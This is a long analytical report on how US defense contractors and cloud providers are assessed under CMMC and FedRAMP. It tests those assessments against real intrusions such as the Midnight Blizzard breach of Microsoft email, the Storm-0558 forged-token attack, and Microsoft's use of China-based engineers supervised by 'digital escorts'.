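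| A milling machine that receives drawings | Specialized asset | Reads the security plan |
| Two shipping computers on the milling machine's network | Contractor risk managed assets | Reads the security plan |
| The 40 employees' laptops | Out of scope | Confirms that the virtual desktops send only a picture |
| The other 460 employees' computers, company email and test servers | Out of scope, if separated | Nothing |

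Even if the assessor judges every item correctly and the company deserves its certificate, hackers who have taken over a laptop in the sales department have several ways to reach the drawings.

Hackers could go through the login service. If they copied its database of credentials, as the Russian hackers did at contractors from 2020, they could obtain an administrator's account. They could then reset an engineer's password, register their own phone for the second login step and open the virtual desktop as that engineer. The assessor has checked the login service's settings, but not the 460 computers from which hackers could attack it.

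Attackers can also reach the enclave through its administrators. If an administrator manages it from the same laptop used for email, a single malicious attachment could be enough to let an attacker in. The firm that monitors the logs may hold passwords for dozens of other customers too, and the assessor examines only the services that firm provides to the company being assessed. According to guidance from Microsoft (2024), the Russian group that broke into Microsoft's email also exploits the trust between service providers and their customers to move from one to the other.

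The department's FAQ requires the virtual desktop server to block copying, printing and file transfers. The second login step must not depend on the laptop, so employees might use a separate hardware token. Hackers who control an engineer's laptop therefore cannot download drawings in bulk or log in without the engineer. But they may be able to record what the laptop displays, or send commands once the engineer has logged in. If the engineer opens 50 drawings a day, the hackers could record 12,000 in 240 working days. That is slower than copying a whole file server, but could be enough for a patient foreign intelligence service.

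Software updates come straight into the enclave, and NIST SP 800-171 requires companies to install security fixes promptly. A vendor that only sells software and holds none of the company's data does not count as an external provider under the rule, so nobody assesses how it builds its updates. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. The US government blames the Russian group Midnight Blizzard for that attack, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* notes. Physical separation would not solve this, since an administrator would still carry the vendor's update in on a USB drive. In a related case in 2011, hackers attacked Lockheed Martin with information stolen from RSA, the supplier of its login tokens.

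### The intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email

Microsoft calls the hackers Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. In late November 2023 they began spraying passwords at a small number of accounts in an old Microsoft test tenant. A tenant is one organization's separate area in a cloud service. They sent the attempts through internet addresses also used by households, which made the attempts hard to detect. One account had a password weak enough to guess and no multifactor login.

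In the test tenant, which did not hold Microsoft's staff email, the hackers found an old test application with high-level access to the company's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program access data with its own permissions, without a user's password. The hackers created more OAuth applications, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to mailboxes. Resetting the first account's password would not have shut the hackers out, because the applications had their own access.

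Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. Its investigators found the activity in email logs, using what they already knew of the group's habits. In its first public statement a week later, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had accessed a "very small percentage" of corporate email accounts, but gave no number. These included the accounts of senior leaders and of staff in cybersecurity and legal roles, and the hackers had taken some emails and attachments. They seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

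At that point Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' systems, source code or AI systems. On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had since used information from the stolen emails to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the hackers were trying to use them. In February they increased some parts of their attack, such as password spraying, by as much as ten times. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

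US agencies were among the customers whose correspondence the hackers took. In its emergency directive *ED 24-02*, CISA said the theft posed a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected civilian agencies to work out what the stolen emails contained. The agencies had until April 30 to reset any exposed credentials and check the login records of the accounts involved. CISA (2024) published the directive on April 11 and warned that other organizations might also be affected.

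The directive did not apply to private contractors or to systems run by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. A contractor that had emailed a password to Microsoft would have had to rely on Microsoft's warning and its own response. CISA closed the directive in January 2026 along with nine others, including the one on SolarWinds, because they had served their purpose, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over*.

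### What an assessor could have seen

FedRAMP's assessors would not normally examine a provider's staff email, since it is not part of the service that agencies buy. Chinese hackers had broken into customers' mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud earlier in 2023. The Russian hackers instead obtained agencies' secrets from emails that the agencies had sent to Microsoft.

Nobody was assessing Microsoft's corporate email under CMMC, but the rule's categories help explain what went wrong. The test environment would not have qualified as an out-of-scope asset, because the old application connected it to the corporate environment. Someone who did not know about that connection could think the test environment was out of scope, since it held no sensitive data. If a company has forgotten about a connection, it will probably be missing from the network diagram that the assessor receives.

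An assessor is more likely to find such a connection from the inside. Microsoft advises organizations to list every user and application with high privileges and to examine most closely those that nobody recognizes or uses. An assessor could ask for the same list for an enclave and question each entry, since requirement 3.1.5 limits each account to the access it needs. The permission would appear on the list even if the application belonged to a test environment outside the boundary.

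Microsoft attributed the intrusion to old systems, not to a flaw in its products. It said its current policies would require multifactor login if the same team set up the test tenant today. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who worked for Microsoft's rival SentinelOne, disagreed. The Stack quotes him as saying that the technique works only on Microsoft's cloud identity and email services, and that other companies had been breached through the same flaws. Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed that the group had had access to its cloud email since May 2023.

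Both Stamos and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the dispute, but it still matters to a contractor with an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft is right, the contractor can largely protect itself by reviewing its own permissions. If the design makes dangerous permissions easy to grant and hard to notice, many contractors will have the same weakness, and an assessor who relies on the provider's authorization is unlikely to find it.

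### Whether enclaves make theft harder

The best argument for an enclave is that most of a company's computers don't need to hold defense drawings. Suppose hackers have a 1 percent chance of taking over each of the pump company's 500 laptops in a given year, independently of the others. If the drawings are on the ordinary network, where any laptop can reach them, hackers have about a 99 percent chance of getting to them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If only the 40 engineers' laptops can open them, the chance falls to about 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

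The shared login service cancels part of this gain. If hackers who get into one of the other 460 laptops capture the login service 30 percent of the time, the overall chance rises from 33 percent to about 53 percent. The enclave is still much better than the open network, but considerably worse than an enclave with its own login service. These numbers are illustrative, and a state hacker who badly wants the drawings may succeed more than 30 percent of the time.

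A separate login service for 40 people should cost little compared with securing 500 laptops, though the engineers would need two accounts and the administrators would need a second computer for managing the enclave. The rule allows a separate service but does not require it. The scoping guide lets a company meet requirements in the enclave with measures it runs for the whole business, and leaves the design to the company. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore differ greatly in how hard it is for an intruder to get from the sales department to the drawings.

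A small enclave is also easier to defend. The company can afford hardware tokens for 40 people and restrict those users to a short list of approved programs. Unusual behavior, which exposed Lockheed's intruder in 2011, is easier to notice when there are few users.

An enclave protects only the data that people put in it. An engineer who finds the virtual desktop slow may describe a part in an ordinary email. CUI that officials forgot to mark may never reach the enclave, much as the Sea Dragon data sat on an unclassified network. An assessor who spends the whole visit on the enclave may have little chance of noticing drawings stored outside it.

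The savings depend on the company. A firm of 20 people who all handle CUI has nobody to leave outside the boundary. The Cyber AB built its own enclave in Microsoft's government cloud and calls the licenses "extremely expensive". It also pays an outside firm to run much of the security. The amounts are blacked out in its published letter, so contractors cannot compare them with the cost of securing a whole network. The Cyber AB argues that two assessors, instead of the three the rule requires, could handle a company with a tightly drawn boundary, which would reduce the fee.

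The Cyber AB also suggests that the government or a large contractor could run a secure environment in which small suppliers do their defense work. This would probably protect a typical machine shop better than its one part-time administrator could. It would also leave many suppliers' drawings in the hands of the same few administrators, giving a foreign intelligence service good reason to put far more effort into breaking in than it would for any one shop.

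## CMMC Level 3 and the NIST requirements against state attackers

The pump company could meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 and still lose its drawings to a foreign intelligence service. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) write in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* that these requirements are "not designed to address the APT", the advanced persistent threat. Their publication, SP 800-172, adds 35 requirements to address that threat, and CMMC Level 3 adopts 24 of them. According to TFiR, a technology news site, a 2018 hack directly inspired the work. The site does not name the hack, but Chinese hackers stole the Sea Dragon submarine data that year.

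### Planning for an intruder who gets in

Ross and colleagues assume that a persistent attacker may get past the best defenses and run malicious code inside the network. They write that some attacks will succeed over a long enough period. They therefore pursue three aims, and only the first is mainly about keeping intruders out.

The first aim is an architecture that resists penetration. Requirement 3.1.2e, for example, allows only devices that the company owns or issues to use its systems, and 3.5.3e blocks machines that the company does not know or trust. A hacker abroad who had guessed an employee's password would also need one of the company's computers. These rules would have made break-ins much harder for the Russian hackers who logged in to contractors' email from 2020, but they do little against someone who has already taken over an employee's laptop.

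The second aim is to limit damage by having people who find intruders quickly and cut the theft short. The third is to build a system that survives compromise. A company can use different products in different places so that one flaw does not expose every machine. It can also plant false files, or split a data set across several servers so that a thief who breaks into one gets only a fragment.

The aims support one another, because slowing an intruder down helps little unless defenders are likely to notice the intrusion. Suppose an intruder needs 4 weeks to find and copy a set of drawings, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing in any given week. The intruder finishes undetected about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If a better architecture stretches the job to 20 weeks, the figure falls to about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). But if defenders have only a 1 percent chance of noticing each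 week, the 20-week job succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).

These requirements apply only to controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with a critical program or an especially valuable asset, and only when an agency writes them into a contract. The agency chooses which ones to use and sets the values that NIST left blank, such as how often a company must test its defenses.

### Five of the requirements in detail

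DIBCAC, the Defense Department's assessment center, inspects Level 3 companies using procedures that NIST published in 2022. NIST also explains each requirement in a few paragraphs, but those explanations are "informational only", so a company can pass without following the advice in them.

At a security operations center (requirement 3.6.1e), analysts collect and investigate alerts from firewalls, servers and laptops to shorten the time an intruder spends in the network. The Defense Department requires the center to operate around the clock, "with allowance for remote/on-call staff". Keeping one person at one desk for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time employees, so many companies will need the on-call option or an outside firm. An assessor might check the duty schedule, call the center at night and review how it handled past alerts, but would find it harder to tell whether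 the person on duty would suspect an intruder who uses a genuine administrator's login.

Threat hunting (3.11.2e) is meant to find intruders that those alerts miss. Analysts search the network for traces such as unusual traffic or altered files, then follow the intruder and disrupt the attack. A hunt exposed the year-long intrusion at a defense organization in 2021. The department requires hunts "on an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant". The "or" could let a company wait until it suspects something, although an assessor might not accept that. The assessor can read the reports of past hunts and ask the analysts what they searched. If a hunt found nothing, the network may have been clean or the hunters may have lacked the skill to find an intruder.

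Isolation (3.13.4e) separates the systems that hold CUI, so an intruder elsewhere in the company has to cross a guarded connection to reach them. Ross and colleagues give examples ranging from virtual networks on shared equipment to dedicated machines with no connection to anything else. The department accepts physical isolation, logical isolation or both, so companies at either end of that range can meet the requirement. Assessors can inspect the firewall rules and try a connection the rules should block. They could also find that the separation depends on a login service the rest of the company uses, as at the pump company, and the requirement's wording does not clearly forbid this.

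Integrity checks (3.14.1e) are meant to stop a computer from running altered software. The vendor calculates a short fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The customer's computer recalculates the hash and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature. The check fails if the program has changed since the vendor signed it. The alternative is a "root of trust", usually a chip, which checks the first code that runs when the machine starts. An assessor can load an altered file and see whether the machine refuses it. RedNovember's fake security patch should fail a signature check if the company checks every update. The SolarWinds back door would have passed, because the hackers inserted it before SolarWinds signed the updates.

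Penetration testing (3.12.1e) comes closest to a trial against a real attacker. At least once a year, or after significant security changes, the company must have experts try to break in, using both automated tools and their own methods. The Cyber AB has proposed a similar test for Level 2. Ross and colleagues advise using skilled, objective testers and suggest "red team" exercises, in which the testers copy a particular adversary. The requirement itself does not say how skilled or independent the experts must be, and it sets no pass mark, so a company can meet it even if the testers reach the drawings in two days. The company would then have to deal with the weaknesses under other requirements, but those let it set its own deadlines.

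### What Level 3 adopts and what it leaves out

The CMMC rule in the eCFR lists the 24 of NIST's 35 requirements that Level 3 adopts. The department left out the other 11.

| Area | Adopted at Level 3 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company-owned devices only (3.1.2e); controlled transfers between separate networks (3.1.3e) | Two-person approval of critical actions (3.1.1e) |
| Training | Training on attackers' methods (3.2.1e); practical exercises (3.2.2e) | None |
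| Equipment records | Trusted record of approved components (3.4.1e); automatic detection of unauthorized ones (3.4.2e); automated inventory (3.4.3e) | None |
| Identification | Machines that prove their identity to each other (3.5.1e); blocking of untrusted machines (3.5.3e) | Automated password management (3.5.2e) |
| Incident response | Round-the-clock operations center (3.6.1e); response team within 24 hours (3.6.2e) | None |
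| Staff | Protection if damaging information emerges about an employee (3.9.2e) | Enhanced screening (3.9.1e) |
| Risk assessment | Threat intelligence (3.11.1e); threat hunting (3.11.2e); automated analysis (3.11.3e); written reasons for security choices (3.11.4e); yearly review of effectiveness (3.11.5e); supply chain checks (3.11.6e) and plan (3.11.7e) | None |
| Testing | Penetration testing (3.12.1e) | None |
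| System design | Isolation (3.13.4e) | Varied technology (3.13.1e); unpredictable changes (3.13.2e); deception (3.13.3e); moving or splitting up data (3.13.5e) |
| Integrity | Integrity checks (3.14.1e); control or separation of factory and test equipment (3.14.3e); use of outside threat information (3.14.6e) | Monitoring for suspicious behavior (3.14.2e); regular rebuilding from a clean copy (3.14.4e); removal of CUI no longer needed (3.14.5e); proof that critical software is correct (3.14.7e) |

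NIST labels each requirement with the aims it supports, and a few support two. Level 3 keeps 14 of the 19 that help a system resist penetration and 11 of the 13 that limit damage, but only 2 of the 7 that help a system survive compromise. Ross and colleagues do not expect any agency to adopt all 35 requirements, but they recommend a balance across the three aims, which Level 3 lacks. A certified company should be harder to enter and quicker to respond than one at Level 2, but if an intruder gets in unnoticed, Level 3 does less to limit the theft.

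The rule does not explain why the department chose these 24. Ross and colleagues describe practical problems that may account for some of the omissions. They write that small organizations may find varied technology impractical, that moving data around makes more work for defenders too, and that proving software correct takes too long for ordinary commercial products. A company that plants false CUI also has to coordinate with the government, or its own engineers might build from a fake drawing. Monitoring overlaps with requirement 3.14.6 of NIST SP 800-171, which contractors must already meet.

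These reasons don't explain why two-person approval, regular rebuilding and the removal of old data were omitted. All three are fairly ordinary measures that are directly relevant to past thefts. In 2021 hackers used stolen credentials to give a printer account access to other people's mailboxes. Under two-person approval, they would have needed a second administrator to agree, or a second stolen account. The same organization had web shells on its mail server. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy would have removed them even if nobody knew about them, although the hackers could have returned with stolen passwords. At the Newport submarine contractor, hackers took 614 gigabytes from one network. If some of those files were left over from finished work, a rule on deleting them would have reduced the loss.

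### How many companies need Level 3, and how many have it

The department estimated in its proposed rule that Level 3 would apply to roughly 1 percent of contractors, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMMC Level 3* (2024). GAO reports roughly 200,000 suppliers, so that would be a couple of thousand companies at most.

A company must first earn a Level 2 certificate from a third-party assessor and close every gap. It then applies to DIBCAC, whose staff assess all 24 Level 3 requirements and may recheck some of the 110 Level 2 requirements. If they find that the company no longer meets one of the 110, they can pause or end the assessment. The final rule, published in the Federal Register in October 2024, sets the minimum for conditional status at 80 percent of the maximum score of 24. A company can therefore win a contract with up to four Level 3 requirements unmet, as long as certain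 critical ones are in place and it meets the unmet ones within 180 days.

The assessment costs much less than meeting the requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the department's estimates for the assessment as $36,308 every three years for a larger company and $7,174 for a small one. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, the four or more people needed to keep one desk at the operations center staffed would cost about $36,000 a month.

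There seems to be no public count of the companies that hold Level 3, but the number is probably small. Only about 2,000 contractors had the Level 2 certificate that Level 3 requires by August 2026, and the department had not planned to require Level 3 generally until November 2027. It could have added Level 3 to selected contracts from November 2026, but the July suspension stopped that phase.

The suspension affects Level 3 more than Level 2. Level 2's 110 requirements stayed in force because they are in the DFARS clause, but Level 3's 24 enhanced requirements were never in that clause, and Level 3 has no self-assessment. When contracting officers removed DIBCAC assessments from contracts, they also removed the only general obligation to meet the enhanced requirements. A program office might still write some of them into its own contract. As of early December 2026, however, most companies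 with the most sensitive unclassified data appear to have no duty to do more to protect it than other companies that hold CUI.

Even when fully in force, Level 3 would not necessarily apply to suppliers that hold the same data. Under the CMMC rule, a subcontractor that handles CUI for a Level 3 company needs only a Level 2 certificate, unless the department asks for more. Hackers who could not get into the main contractor might find the same drawings at a supplier without a security operations center. The thieves who took the F-35 flight test plan may have done something similar, since Lockheed Martin had shared F-35 data with its partners.

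NIST opened a draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3 for comment in November 2024, according to Friedman's *NIST publishes draft update to advanced persistent threats publication* (2024), and later issued a final public draft. A finished revision would not change Level 3 unless the department amended the CMMC rule, which specifies the February 2021 edition.

### Whether the enhanced requirements work

No tests or breach figures for companies that meet the enhanced requirements appear to be public. GAO recommended in 2021 that the department develop outcome-based performance measures for CMMC and reports that the department did so, but no Level 3 results seem to have been published. The case for the requirements therefore rests on past intrusions. Lockheed Martin's analysts say they stopped the 2011 intruder by noticing unusual requests for data, and a hunt exposed the hackers in 2021. Both suggest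 that skilled people looking for intruders can find them, but we can't tell from these cases how often an average operations center would.

Breach counts may not show for years whether Level 3 reduces the risk of a breach. Suppose 20 companies hold Level 3 and each would have a 20 percent chance of a breach in a year without it. We would expect four breaches if Level 3 made no difference and two if it halved the risk. But even if it made no difference, there would be about a 21 percent chance of two or fewer. Level 3 companies should also be better at discovering intrusions, so they might report more breaches than other companies while losing less data.

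A Level 3 assessment does not systematically test a company's defenses directly, though that would be quicker. The CMMC rule defines an assessment as finding out whether security measures work as intended and produce "the desired outcome with respect to meeting the security requirements". A company required to have an operations center therefore achieves the desired outcome if the center is properly staffed and running, even if it has never caught an attacker.

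Two companies that each have a round-the-clock security operations center, regular threat hunts and a yearly penetration test could both earn a Level 3 certificate, even if one has a 10 percent chance of detecting an intruder each week and the other has 1 percent. To tell them apart, the department would need to know how long intruders go undetected at each company.

The department could estimate this by hiring testers to break in without warning the operations center. The testers would use methods described in CISA advisories and try to reach a marked file. The department would record whether they reached it and how many days passed before anyone noticed. Ross and colleagues note that testers work within limits on time, resources and skill, while a foreign intelligence service can try for years. If hired testers reach the file in a week, a state probably could too, but their failure wouldn't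 show that the company could stop a state.

Level 3 companies should already have some of this evidence, because they must run penetration tests every year. A company must keep its evidence files for six years, but the department's database receives only the result for each objective, the names of the files and their digital fingerprints. DIBCAC's assessors may read the test reports during a visit. If the department collected the reports, it could compare how far testers got at different companies. It would also have to choose the testers itself, because a company that knows its customer will read the report has a reason to hire lenient ones.

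## FedRAMP authorization and the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud

A contractor that keeps its controlled unclassified information (CUI) in the cloud relies on an assessment of the cloud provider's defenses. In the spring of 2023, Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email on a Microsoft service that had held a FedRAMP authorization for more than eight years.

### How a cloud service reaches FedRAMP High

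On the traditional path, the provider first writes a system security plan, which describes the service, how it meets each control in the High baseline, and which controls the customer has to operate. The provider then chooses and pays a FedRAMP-recognized outside assessor to plan the tests, examine the service and write a security assessment report. Microsoft security architect Richard Wakeman (2024), in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, lists these documents and a penetration testing report as parts of Microsoft's package.

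An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. Agency staff review the package, and an official signs an authorization to operate, which accepts the risk for that agency. The official can sign before the provider has fixed every weakness, as long as the remaining ones are in a plan with deadlines. FedRAMP's own office then reviews the package and, if satisfied, lists the service as authorized on the public FedRAMP Marketplace website.

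Agencies that adopt the service later still sign their own authorizations to operate, but their staff can rely on the existing package instead of commissioning new tests. FedRAMP (2026) also forbids agencies from adding their own security requirements to an approved service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need", though agencies may still ask questions.

Reusing an authorization avoids a lot of duplicated effort, but it makes every agency depend on the first review. If each agency had a 20 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw, ten independent reviews would together have about an 89 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while ten agencies relying on the first review would have a 20 percent chance. A shared review can be more thorough than any of the ten would have been, but it would have to be more than four times as likely to find the flaw to match their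 combined chance.

In 2026, FedRAMP renamed its High level Class D and its Moderate level Class C, and began calling its authorizations "certifications" to distinguish them from an agency's authorization to operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). For now, a service can reach Class D only with an agency sponsor on the traditional path (Elevate, *FedRAMP Controls*). As of early November, FedRAMP had issued no Class D certifications under 20x, the faster process that will replace that path (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026).

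### A key from 2016

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token that the email service accepts in place of another login. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts without logging in, so passwords and multifactor login do not stop them.

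In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging authentication tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. Most of what outsiders know comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security, interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft and its main competitors. It attributed the group to China and concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened".

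The stolen key should have been useless for two reasons. The first was that Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process was linked to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The second was that the key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, while businesses and agencies log in through a separate system with its own keys. But some customers had asked for one place to look up the active keys of both systems, and Microsoft provided a common list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, its email service, therefore accepted a pass signed with a consumer key for a government mailbox. The key and this flaw together gave the hackers access to "essentially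 any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

The hackers used their access selectively, entering the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken traveled to Beijing.

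The State Department was the first to notice the breach, when its security operations center saw unusual access to its mail systems on June 15. The next day, a custom alert that staff called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The analysts had recorded which applications normally opened mailboxes and written rules to flag anything different. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated and called Microsoft that day. Like the Lockheed Martin analysts in 2011, they caught someone with working credentials by noticing an unusual request for data.

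Their alert depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license and learned of the theft from Microsoft on June 23, although the hackers had been in its mailboxes since at least June 6. Microsoft could not supply the earlier logs because it had not collected them. Microsoft had also missed the forged tokens. It first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and did not realize until June 26 that they were signing their own tokens.

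When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a "crash dump", a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which staff had moved to a less protected network. It soon realized it had no evidence that any dump contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The group had also been in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through an engineer whose device it had compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's company. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. Google linked the 2011 RSA theft to at least one entity tied to the group, so people connected to it may also have stolen the secrets that hackers used against Lockheed.

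The Board based its conclusion that the breach was preventable partly on what other providers did. Google rebuilt its login system after a Chinese intrusion in 2009. Where possible, it records each login token it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged one even if the signature is valid. Oracle requires each customer to have its own keys, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Either design would have stopped this theft or made it far smaller.

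### Whether an assessor would have examined the key

According to ProPublica's March 2026 investigation of FedRAMP, the affected government service was the Government Community Cloud (GCC). FedRAMP's official listing, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, puts GCC at Moderate, certified since November 20, 2014, with 97 authorizations and 436 reuses. Microsoft's customer description, *Office 365 GCC*, says the service supports High. The official listing is better evidence, and Wakeman, writing for Microsoft, also puts GCC at Moderate, the minimum for contractors' CUI.

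The breach is therefore not direct evidence about the High level, but GCC mailboxes also depended on a login service authorized at that level. Wakeman explains that Microsoft divides its government offering into two packages. Exchange Online is in the Office 365 package, while Entra ID, which handles logins for businesses and agencies, is in a package for the Azure cloud, authorized at High.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer login system, which was not one of the systems that agencies knew they were using and is not among the services Wakeman names in either package. Those lists are incomplete and the packages are confidential, but FedRAMP's assessors probably had no reason to examine a login system for private Hotmail accounts. The flaw in checking signatures, by contrast, was in Exchange Online, which was plainly inside the boundary and which Microsoft had paid assessors to examine.

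Even so, the flaw would have been hard to find by testing. CISA later tried to recreate the attack and could not forge a token without the key. A penetration tester would have had the same problem unless someone thought to ask Microsoft for a test token signed with a consumer key and Microsoft provided one. It would have been simpler to request a list of all the keys that Exchange Online trusted, with their creation dates, because a consumer key from 2016 would have stood out.

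No requirement clearly obliged an assessor to go that far. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". Microsoft could therefore have had every control in the baseline and still been open to this attack. GCC's authorization showed that an assessor had checked a list of controls and that dozens of agencies had accepted the remaining risk. It rested on the assumption that the service would reject a token signed by the wrong system. Months later, an overlooked connection also let Russian hackers into Microsoft's corporate email.

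A High authorization would have brought more controls and closer attention, but the Board criticized federal requirements in general, so there is little reason to think the higher level would have closed the gap.

### The review of GCC High

Microsoft also sells GCC High, a separate version for more sensitive information. Authorizing it took almost five years, and ProPublica reconstructed the process from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

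The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. In early 2020 the department accepted the risk and deployed the service, and in April the package reached FedRAMP's office. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted, since anyone who intercepts unencrypted data can read it. Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole service, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of Exchange Online alone. They received a paper on encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted along the way. According to the reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

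The 2023 theft led FedRAMP to take a harder line with Microsoft. The White House's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, for a briefing, and Conrad came away believing the White House would support a firm position. That October Conrad ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions, writing that FedRAMP still lacked "visibility into the security gaps". At a meeting in December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticized FedRAMP's work. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the GCC High decisions.

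A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High. It found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still recommended authorization with conditions, partly because refusing would have affected agencies that already used the service. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

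Microsoft disputes much of this account. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that no standard existed for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". A spokesperson said that Microsoft had provided comprehensive documentation, had never received the team's critical findings, and had since met the conditions. In *Built on Trust* (2026), Microsoft executive Paul Lorimer called the reporting "flawed" and described a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by the Justice Department, outside assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer added that plans for fixing remaining problems are normal in an authorization.

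Both accounts can be partly right. Missing diagrams do not prove that Microsoft left data unencrypted, and ProPublica reported no theft from GCC High that better encryption would have stopped. But the review was not exhaustive if the team got through only two services. If ProPublica's documents are accurate, the authorization showed that the sponsor and the assessor were satisfied, and that FedRAMP preferred a conditional approval to disrupting existing users. An outsider who sees "High" in the Marketplace would reasonably infer much more than that.

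Microsoft's assessors were less satisfied than their official work suggested, according to a former reviewer. Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism in confidence if they did not want to raise it with a paying client, but an agency reading only the assessor's report would not see that criticism. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective action plan for not pushing Microsoft harder. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest and says assessors should report problems formally.

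Defense contractors were more exposed to this weakness than agencies were. Their contracts allow a cloud service that is "equivalent" to FedRAMP Moderate, and according to Wakeman, equivalence requires every step of an authorization except FedRAMP's own review. In April 2024, six months after Conrad's email, Wakeman told contractors that Microsoft's evidence for GCC High would be enough, and called FedRAMP's open questions "outstanding administrative concerns". Boeing was among the companies that bought the service. A contractor that relied on equivalence had Kratos's assessment but no approval from FedRAMP, which had found Kratos too lenient.

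### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. The department required people who handle such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

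Microsoft met this rule with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China opened a request, and an escort in the United States accepted it and met the engineer in an online call. The engineer sent commands and the escort entered them into the government system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of sessions a month. It advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required.

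NIST's guidance on maintenance says escorts should be cleared and technically qualified. A clearance is evidence that a person can be trusted, but it does not help that person recognize a harmful command. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious program named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea".

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that its internal Lockbox process reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement, called the remaining risk "minimal" because of safeguards such as audit logs. Logs would help investigators after an attack, but they don't stop a harmful command from running, which is the escort's job. ProPublica did not find that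 any escorted engineer had carried out an attack, though an outsider would have difficulty establishing that.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Defense Department's IT agency, reviewed and accepted a Microsoft security plan that mentioned escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page version that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. In a few paragraphs about two thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel". It did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts could work for a staffing company. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement. It had also demonstrated the process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials.

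An assessor could have confirmed that every session had a cleared escort, and the plan would have been accurate but incomplete. Approving it meant assuming that the escorts understood the work they supervised and that officials knew who the "non-screened personnel" were. Both Microsoft's answers and the officials' questions were inadequate. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, described the officials' failure as "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

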